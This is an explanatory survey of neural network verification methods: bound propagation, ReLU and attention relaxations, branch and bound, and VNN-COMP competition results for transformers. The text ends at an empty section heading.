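# How the neural network verification community responded to large language models

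## What neural network verifiers did before large language models

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in a stated set. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that somebody tried. They built their tools for small networks, mainly image classifiers and controllers for aircraft and other machines. After 2022, when large language models came into wide use, they faced networks with billions of parameters that produce open-ended text. Some researchers extended the old methods, some replaced proofs with statistical methods, and some turned to the code that the models write or to physical control systems.

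### The verification question

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common choice is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each position in a layer is called a neuron. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets them.

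A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, needs two more things: a set X of allowed inputs and a property ψ that the output must have. Together they form the specification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the question as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

or in words: for all x in the set X, does f(x) satisfy the property? In practice verifiers come at it from the other side and look for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output violates the property. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none can exist proves it.

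Choosing which properties to prove can be difficult. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier that should recognize animals. Proving that it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats would require a mathematical definition of which pixel values show a dog, and anybody who had such a definition would probably not need the network. The field mostly avoided this problem by verifying local robustness instead. For a photograph x₀ that the classifier labels correctly as a dog, this means checking whether it gives the same label to every image within a small distance ε of x₀. The check requires only one labelled example and the assumption that tiny changes do not turn a dog into something else.

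Under the usual distance, each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps out of 255, which is hardly visible. An image has 3,072 such values, so even if each could take only five whole-number values, the set would hold up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so robustness means that the dog score minus the score of any other class stays above zero for every image in the set.

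Properties other than robustness can also be stated precisely. Bollig also lists fairness (for example, a loan decision must not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes) and equivalence (a small network must give the same answers as the large one it is meant to replace).

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite yes or no, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness can take far more computation. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the paper that introduced the early verifier Reluplex proved that checking the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

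### Bounding a network layer by layer

No computer can check 5³⁰⁷² images one by one. The dominant alternative is bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's values, layer by layer, that hold for every allowed input. If the limits at the output satisfy the property, the proof is finished.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u. A positive weight gives its largest contribution at the top of the input's range, a negative weight at the bottom. Splitting W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ gives

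lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

For ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval is enough. The whole computation takes little more time than running the network twice.

Its weakness shows in a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

The interval method gives [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, so it gives [−4, 4] for their sum z. But z cannot reach 4, because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The method misses this because it does not track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

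Linear bounds keep that record by writing each limit as a linear expression in the original inputs rather than as a number. Here the x₂ terms cancel, so z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. Since x₁ lies in [−1, 1], this gives the exact range of z, [−2, 2].

The factor of two in this toy case grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this growth on classifiers of handwritten digits with 256 neurons per layer, using a version of their verifier that replaced linear bounds with intervals at some intermediate layers. With two layers, which needed no such replacement, the results matched the standard method up to rounding error. With four layers they were off by roughly 4 to 6, and with six layers by more than 700. The looser limits were still sound, but limits that are off by hundreds can't be used to prove which class has the highest score.

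### The linear relaxation of ReLU

ReLU has a kink at zero, so no single linear expression describes it everywhere. The CROWN method, also known as DeepPoly, handles this with a linear relaxation, which encloses the function between two straight lines.

Let a neuron's value before ReLU lie in [l, u]. If l is at least zero, ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most zero, the output is always zero. Either way the neuron is stable and the linear description is exact. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

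α·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the ReLU graph over [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how a verifier combines interval and linear bounds. A quick interval pass first identifies the unstable neurons. The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower linear bound in terms of the previous layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which bound applies. Before this final pass, the verifier runs similar backward passes from the intermediate layers, because narrower ranges there give tighter linear bounds. The property to be proved is added as a final linear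 layer. To prove y₁ ≤ y₂, for instance, the verifier computes an upper bound on y₁ − y₂ and checks that it is at most zero.

The earlier example shows what the relaxation costs once ReLU comes in. Keep y₁ and y₂ as before, but let the output be w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). Its true range is [0, 2]. Intervals give [0, 4]. Both neurons range over [−2, 2], so the upper line for each is y/2 + 1, and the sum of the two lines is

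w ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

That upper limit is tighter than 4 but still looser than the true maximum. The lower limit depends on the slope α. If both neurons use the same α, then w ≥ α(y₁ + y₂) = 2αx₁, which can fall as low as −2α. A slope of 1 gives the useless limit −2, and a slope of 0 gives the exact answer 0. No single slope suits every neuron in a real network, so the extension α-CROWN searches for a good value for each slope using gradient methods, the kind of step-by-step optimization that trains networks.

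### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification requires that w never exceed 2.5. This is true, but the limit of 3 is too loose to prove it, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". Branch and bound reaches a definite answer by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one, repeating this until every case is decided.

A natural split for a ReLU network is on the sign of an unstable neuron's input, because the neuron is exactly linear in each case. We start with y₁.

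- If y₁ < 0, then ReLU(y₁) = 0 and w ≤ y₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this case is finished.
- If y₁ ≥ 0, then ReLU(y₁) = y₁ and the limit is y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The case needs another split, on y₂.
- With y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, w = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- With y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ < 0, w = y₁ ≤ 2.

In every remaining case, w is at most 2, so the property holds. If the specification had required w ≤ 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where w = 2.

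A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, which is why the worst case is exponential. Verifiers keep the tree small by tightening the bounds so that most branches close early. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the sign conditions into the bound computation and evaluates thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

Still, verification takes considerable computing time even for image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of α,β-CROWN on six such classifiers, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, including 14% of the tasks for one network. Many images also get no guarantee. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly,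 but the verifier could certify only 66.0% at ε = 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were roughly 57% and 35%.

LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes in floating-point arithmetic, so its proofs are sound only up to rounding errors.

### The people and the competition

The community consists largely of university groups. α,β-CROWN comes from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, NeuralSAT from George Mason University, NNV from Vanderbilt and CORA from the Technical University of Munich. PyRAT is developed by the French research institute CEA-List. These groups meet at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which aims to bring together researchers in AI and in formal methods (the mathematical checking of software and hardware). SAIV's 2025 proceedings describe it as the successor to two earlier workshops.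 The field is small. SAIV's 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, contain 17 full papers and 4 competition papers chosen from 34 submissions.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules that put soundness first. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues). It came first again in 2026, among 13 tools. Vibecheck, a new tool, finished close behind. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

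The 2026 results also suggest how much verifiers gain from searching beyond simple bounds. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching, settled 1,551. α,β-CROWN found somewhat more counterexamples (1,182 against 1,007) and far more proofs (1,982 against 544). Part of the gap in proofs must come from hardware and engineering, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. But the pattern fits the theory, because proving a property requires bounds tight enough for every input, while one bad input is enough to refute it.

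The competition's benchmarks, of which Kaulen and colleagues give an overview, show what counted as a normal network in this field.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences, each condensed to 30 numbers, into two classes | 4,000 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet | Recognizes 200 classes of small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
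| VGGNet16 | Recognizes objects in larger photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

VGGNet16 is an outlier, and its size flatters the tools somewhat, because some of its tasks let only a single pixel change.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands or more. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. Today's language models are based on a design called the transformer, in which self-attention layers alternate with layers of the ordinary kind described above. The self-attention layers combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages. In models that generate text, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

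At the last position the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If there were only three possible next tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Up to this point, a language model is a fixed function from numbers to numbers, like any other network.

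The software generates text by running that function in a loop. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end token or the response reaches a length limit. A response of 100 tokens therefore takes 100 runs, each of which depends on the tokens drawn before it. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of that length.

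### The assumptions that no longer hold

The classical methods assume a small network, and memory alone is a problem for a language model with billions of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with a single hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights. The weights took up some 4 gigabytes, and the computation needed almost 27 gigabytes at its peak. A faster or larger machine helps with memory, but it doesn't reduce how much the bounds loosen from layer to layer or how many cases branch and bound may have to visit.

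These verifiers also assume a continuous input region. Pixel brightness can change by a small amount, and every point in the box of allowed changes around a photograph is still an image. Tokens are discrete, so no word lies one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". A verifier can draw a box around a token's embedding, but nearly all the points inside it correspond to no token, and a harmless rewording of the sentence may lie far outside it.

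Finally, the output property has to be a simple inequality, such as one score staying above another. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, was built around linear constraints like this, and the bounding methods require them. For a language model, an inequality between two next-token scores is easy to write down, but proving it establishes little about the finished response. The properties people care about, such as a chatbot never giving dangerous medical advice, concern whole texts produced by many random draws. This is a harder form of Bollig's problem of defining a dog. With image classifiers, researchers could avoid the definition by starting from a labelled photograph, because the right answer for all its near neighbours was the same label. They can't do this for an open-ended question, because it has no single right answer.

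## Bounding the output of a transformer's attention layers

The first researchers to verify transformers set aside open-ended text and worked with transformers that read a sentence and pick a label, so the property to prove was again that one score stays above another. The remaining difficulty was the attention layers, which the methods for ReLU networks could not handle.

### The attention formula

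A sentence of n tokens enters an attention layer as a table X with one row of numbers per token. The layer multiplies X by three trained weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token, and collects them in the tables Q, K and V. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query. For the token at position i, this means

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d
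aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢₙ))
zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

The score sᵢⱼ measures how strongly token i draws on token j. Softmax turns the scores into weights, just as it turns a model's final scores into probabilities. The output zᵢ is the weighted average of the values.

In an attention layer, the query and the key both vary with the input, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights. Softmax then divides one uncertain number by another, and the last step multiplies uncertain attention weights by uncertain values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first method for verifying transformers, calls this problem cross-nonlinearity. It also describes a cross-position dependency, in which every output row depends on every input row,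 so uncertainty about one word spreads to the whole sentence in a single layer.

The number of products is large even in small models. With 32 tokens and queries of length 64, computing the scores takes 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 multiplications, and computing the weighted averages takes the same number. A transformer layer also runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

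In most of this work, the specification lets the embedding of one word move by at most a distance ε while the other words stay fixed. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. Since all the methods are sound, a larger certified radius for the same network and sentence means tighter bounds.

### Enclosing a product between two planes

Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation from lines to planes. Suppose earlier layers have established that q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k lies in [k_L, k_U]. Then q − q_L and k_U − k are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0 gives an upper plane, and the same step with (q − q_L)(k − k_L) ≥ 0 gives a lower one:

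qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U
qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L

Let q lie in [1, 3] and k in [−1, 2]. The plane 2q + k − 2 bounds the product qk from above, and the plane −q + k + 1 bounds it from below. At q = 1, k = 0, both planes equal the true product, 0. At q = 3, k = 0, the true product is still 0, but the planes allow any value from −2 to 4.

Over the whole rectangle, the planes range from −3 to 6, the same range interval arithmetic gives. Their advantage is that they are linear in q and k, which are approximately linear in the word's embedding. The verifier can therefore substitute one expression into another and cancel terms, as in the ReLU case.

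Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane has a smaller average gap to the product over the rectangle. In their proof, they also found a second plane on each side with the same average gap. They kept the first, a choice that later mattered.

### Softmax and its division

To bound softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponential, add up those bounds for the denominator, bound the reciprocal 1/x, and multiply the exponential's bounds by the reciprocal's. The exponential curves upwards, so over any input range, the straight line between the curve's endpoints is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. The same holds for 1/x when x is positive.

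The tangent to the exponential must stay above zero, because its values go into a denominator. For scores between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint falls to −7.4 at 0. Shi and colleagues therefore move the point of contact to 0.99, which keeps the line just above zero. The line then fits poorly at 4, where it reaches about 10.8 and the exponential is 54.6.

Layer normalization, which divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, causes a similar problem. When the lower limit on the standard deviation is close to zero, the upper limit on the result becomes very large. Shi and colleagues removed this division from their networks. Accuracy on Yelp, a collection of customer reviews, hardly changed (91.5% against 91.7% for one-layer models), but the average certified radius rose from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that would change the label. The certificates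 therefore apply to transformers that were altered to make them easier to verify, and several later groups made the same change.

### Mixing forward and backward bounds

Backward substitution, the tighter way to combine linear bounds, becomes computationally demanding in attention layers. Since every position depends on every other, the verifier must keep a separate matrix of coefficients for each pair of positions. In a network with m sublayers and an input of n positions, the number of matrices grows with m²n².

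Shi and colleagues avoid this by working forwards through attention layers. They express each bound directly in terms of the perturbed word's embedding and carry it to the next operation. They still work backwards through the other layers, where positions do not interact. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the stored forward bounds, which relate the result directly to the input. The number of matrices then grows with m²n.

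A fully forward method is faster than the mixed one, but its bounds are looser. A forward pass applies upper or lower bounds at every step, so errors add up in absolute size, while a backward pass first lets positive and negative weights cancel. In a test on small Yelp models with the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to the embedding), the fully backward method certified an average radius of 3.74 in 141 seconds, the mixed method 3.73 in 24 seconds, and the fully forward method 2.17 in 13 seconds.

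The main experiment used ten test sentences per dataset and networks of up to three layers. The table gives average radii on Yelp, measured in straight-line (L2) distance.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Intervals are useless here, and the planes improve on them by a factor of over a thousand even with one layer. The new bounds also weaken quickly as layers are added. With one layer, they guarantee the label out to 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, but with three layers this falls to 7%. On SST, a collection of movie reviews, it fell more slowly, from 69% to 29%. These percentages somewhat understate the method, because a point that corresponds to no word could change the label at a shorter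 distance. But networks of different depths were about equally accurate, and the distance to the nearest label-changing word barely changed, so most of the decline probably comes from the bounds rather than the networks. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

### Zonotopes

In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) replaced the pairs of planes with zonotopes in their verifier, DeepT. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, called generators, and a point may move along each generator by any amount between −1 and 1 times its length (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). Quantities that depend on the same input share generators, so the verifier can detect when their movements cancel.

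Adding zonotopes is exact, but multiplying them is not, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes. The running example shows why. Write q = 2 + e₁ and k = 0.5 + 1.5e₂, with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1. Their product is

qk = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 3e₂ + 1.5e₁e₂

The last term is not linear, so a zonotope cannot represent it. A simple remedy is to replace e₁e₂ with a new, independent variable e₃ that also ranges from −1 to 1. This gives the range [−4, 6], while the true range is [−3, 6]. Each replacement adds a generator and discards the new term's dependence on the old ones.

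DeepT extends the classical zonotope, whose variables each range independently, to regions defined by L1 and L2 distance. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that DeepT's certified radii are on average 28 times larger than the previous best. DeepT also handles attacks that can replace every word in a long sentence with any of its synonyms, and it is 100 to 1,000 times faster than checking every combination.

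Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge DeepT less favourably. They say it is notably faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not verify more. The two assessments may rest on different baselines, since the 2020 method has both a mixed and a fully backward version. These versions were nearly equal on the small models above but may not be in deeper networks.

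### Tighter bounds on softmax

The methods so far replace a curve with a straight line at every step of softmax, and the errors build up. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) wait until the end to make a linear approximation. They first derive a convex (upward-curving) lower bound and a concave (downward-curving) upper bound on each softmax output. A tangent plane never rises above a convex function or falls below a concave one, so one tangent plane to each bound is enough for bound propagation.

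There are two ways to derive these bounds. One uses the exponentials and the reciprocal in softmax. The other first takes the logarithm of softmax, which leads to the convex function log(e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)). The logarithmic upper bound is provably at least as tight as the other, and its average gap in simulations was about half as large. The older linear upper bound could be ten or more times looser than a constant bound.

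How much this helps depends on the network. Wei and colleagues tested three attention-based classifiers of handwritten digits on 500 images each. When each pixel could change by up to 5/256 of its range, the share of images certified for the middle-sized classifier rose from 30.0% with the linear bounds to 71.6% with the best new ones. On a transformer for SST sentences, the gain was never much more than two percentage points. A better softmax bound cannot tighten loose bounds elsewhere in the network, such as those on the products that feed into softmax.

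In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tighten this step further by taking into account that the network uses the softmax output to average the tokens' values. They find the largest possible weighted average when the values are fixed and each score may vary within an interval. Raising one score pulls the average towards that token's value, which increases the average if the value is above the weighted average of the others and decreases it if the value is below. The direction does not depend on the score itself, so each score can move to one end of its interval without lowering the average. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that the exact maximum lies at a corner of the box of scores, where every score is at an end of its interval. The calculation treats the scores as independent, so it is exact for the box but not for the network as a whole.

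### Blending two planes

The second upper plane that Shi and colleagues had left unused comes from (q_U − q)(k − k_L) ≥ 0. The example then has two upper planes:

U₁ = 2q + k − 2
U₂ = −q + 3k + 3

| Point | True product | U₁ | U₂ | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, k = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| q = 3, k = 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

U₁ is exact at the first point and U₂ at the second. Any blend (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, with α between 0 and 1, is also a valid upper bound, because both planes lie above the product everywhere in the rectangle.

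Huang and colleagues point out that every blend has the same average gap, 1.5 in this example. Average tightness therefore gives no reason to prefer one to another. A robustness proof depends on how tight the bounds are at the input where the correct label's lead is smallest, not on average tightness. Nobody knows that input in advance, but the verifier can adjust every α by gradient methods to raise the proven lower limit on the lead. This applies the idea behind α-CROWN to products.

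Huang and colleagues also propose a curved alternative. For the example, their upper bound is

qk − 0.75(q − 2)² − (1/3)(k − 0.5)² + 1.5

This dome touches the true product at all four corners of the rectangle and has an average gap of 1 instead of 1.5. Because the dome is concave, the verifier can use its tangent plane at any point of the rectangle and adjust that point. The tangent at the centre is 0.5q + 2k + 0.5, which is the average of U₁ and U₂. Huang and colleagues report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not, and that its advantage grew with network depth.

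### BuFFeT

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same family of blends by another route. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the observation that the smaller of the two upper planes is a better bound than either alone. In the example it gives the exact value 0 at both points. But the minimum of two planes has a crease, and passing creased bounds through many layers would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum as

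min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

and then apply the standard relaxation of ReLU. Since the formula subtracts the ReLU term, only a lower line αx is necessary, and inserting it gives the blend (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Setting α = 0 reproduces the bound of Shi and colleagues. The lower bounds on the product work in the same way.

BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based one, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 using a rule from ReLU verification. It chooses α = 1 if the range of U₁ − U₂ extends further above zero than below, and α = 0 if it extends further below. But when the verifier computes this range from the intervals of q and k alone, as the published formula does, the range always extends equally far in both directions, as with [−6, 6] in the example. Any difference between the two sides must then come from rounding or from a finer calculation that tracks how q and k depend on the same input.

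The optimizing version, o-BuFFeT, treats all α values as adjustable. It computes the proven lower limit on the correct label's lead, changes the α values to raise it, and repeats until the limit is positive, which completes the proof. Stopping early is safe because the bounds are sound for every α between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once and do not generate any. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. Each task perturbed one word, with the change measured in L1 distance. For each task, the researchers doubled ε until the proof failed, then searched for the largest value at which it still succeeded. The baseline was the mixed method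 of Shi and colleagues.

With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as the baseline's on SST and slightly larger on Yelp. With six layers, they were up to 1.8 times the baseline's for r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. Typical improvements were smaller than these maximums.

Liu and colleagues attribute the growth with depth to deeper networks having more places where better bounds help. The formulas suggest two more specific reasons. First, when only one word varies, the first layer has just one score in which both factors are uncertain, that of the perturbed word with itself. The planes are exact for all the other scores because at least one factor is fixed. From the second layer on, every position depends on the perturbed word, so all n² scores need the relaxation. Second, the errors compound, because the largest gap between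 a plane and the product equals the width of q's interval times the width of k's. If looser bounds in one layer double both widths in the next, the gap there quadruples.

The rule-based version did worse than the baseline in a few cases, on the six-layer Yelp model and both TinyBERT models. The optimizing version did worse once, on the three-layer Yelp model. Its search can start from random α values, and in one example it took about 600 steps to overtake the baseline. Starting from α = 0 would prevent results worse than the baseline, since the first step would then match it. Liu and colleagues mention this as a way to save time in future work.

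The price of o-BuFFeT is computing time. The table shows average seconds per SST task on two graphics processors.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Across all models, o-BuFFeT took 33 to 97 times as long as the baseline. The ratio did not rise with depth, because each optimization step takes about as long as one baseline run.

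In a smaller test on the three-layer SST model with a fixed ε, o-BuFFeT raised the proven lower bound on the correct label's lead by an average of 0.5%. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.2%, and the two methods together raised it by 1.6%. The methods therefore complement each other, but neither changes the bound much at this depth. The main experiment did not include DeepT or the method of Huang and colleagues, so it does not show which recent verifier is the tightest.

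### Splitting products and exact verification

One plane cannot follow a curved surface, however well the verifier chooses α. Branch and bound can reduce the gap by splitting the intervals. If the verifier splits q's interval [1, 3] at 2, the upper plane for the right half becomes 2q + 2k − 4. At q = 3, k = 0, this plane gives 2, where the original gave 4. Halving one interval halves the largest gap. Liu and colleagues note that verifiers already use branch and bound to refine linear relaxations. In 2025, Zhouxing Shi, who was first author on the 2020 method, and five coauthors extended it to general nonlinear functions.

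Splitting helps less with products than with ReLU neurons. A single split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, but a product of two uncertain numbers stays curved however narrow their ranges are, so more splits shrink the error without removing it. Each attention head also has tens of thousands of products, far more than the verifier can try splitting.

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) obtained exact answers by replacing softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces. They then gave the whole problem, including attention's products, to an optimization solver that can handle quadratic terms. Their networks predicted from driving data whether a car was about to leave its lane. The sparsemax transformers were generally more accurate than ordinary networks of similar size but tended to be less robust. Loose bounds cannot explain that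 difference, because the method is exact. However, the method works only for small networks.

Nearly all of these methods target encoder-only models, but most language models that write text are decoder-only, meaning that each position uses only itself and earlier positions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for decoder-only models. ARC-Tran rewrites the attention computation as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary. It can then bound each step in turn without tracking every pair of positions, but the equivalence holds only for single-layer transformers.

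## How large a transformer the verifiers can handle

Teams designed most of the tests in the previous section for their own verifiers. VNN-COMP instead gives every tool the same tasks. Its text benchmark, safeNLP, does not include the transformer in the proof, so the best shared test uses vision transformers. These cut an image into square patches and process them the way a language model processes tokens.

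### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and deliberately kept its two networks small, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters according to Kaulen and colleagues. One network has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 photograph into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. The team also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which divides by a constant once training is over. Verifiers can treat this as a linear step, which avoids the division by an uncertain number that caused trouble for Shi and colleagues. The networks were trained mainly on adversarially altered images, which makes a network more robust. They label about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly.

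Each task is to prove, within 100 seconds, that an image's label stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255, a single brightness step. The designers dropped most images for which a long search found a counterexample, as well as those that a basic CROWN-like method could certify, and kept 100 images per network. Because of this filtering, the share of tasks a tool solves doesn't measure the share of all images it could certify.

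In 2025 the benchmark was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams vote to include in the regular one. In 2026 it was in the regular track, as was VGGNet16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters. No tool found a counterexample on either benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report the following numbers of proofs for 2026.

| Tool | Vision transformers (200 tasks) | VGGNet16 (18 tasks) |
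|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 15 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 |

ACT's perfect score warrants some caution. The tool, from the University of New South Wales, gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks in the same track. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers for 100 classes, it proved 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. These results don't show that its transformer proofs are wrong, but the competition penalizes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

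The 2025 results show that a high score can be misleading. On an earlier edition of the 100-class benchmark, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV still got the top score on that benchmark under the strict rule for checking counterexamples. Under a second count that allowed for tiny rounding errors, 19 of NNV's results were incorrect. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

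### Why parameter count misleads

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 tasks but left 77 of the 200 transformer tasks open, although VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. Attention is harder to bound than the layers of VGGNet16, but differences between the specifications matter too.

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how many of its inputs can vary. In some VGGNet16 tasks only one pixel changes, while in the transformer tasks all 3,072 input values do. Another benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 of its tasks, partly because many of the weights are zero.

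The size of the input region also matters. The MetaRoom benchmark has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its tasks cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 tasks. A benchmark on the stability of a drone's controller is much smaller, with 275 parameters and six inputs as listed by Ladner and colleagues, but its tasks cover large parts of the drone's range of possible states. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 tasks, but no other tool settled more than nine.

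Even when two networks compute the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some of its stable neurons become unstable, which gives the verifier more neurons to approximate or split. Training for verifiability can make verification easier by producing a network with fewer unstable neurons or tighter bounds.

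### Looseness grows with depth

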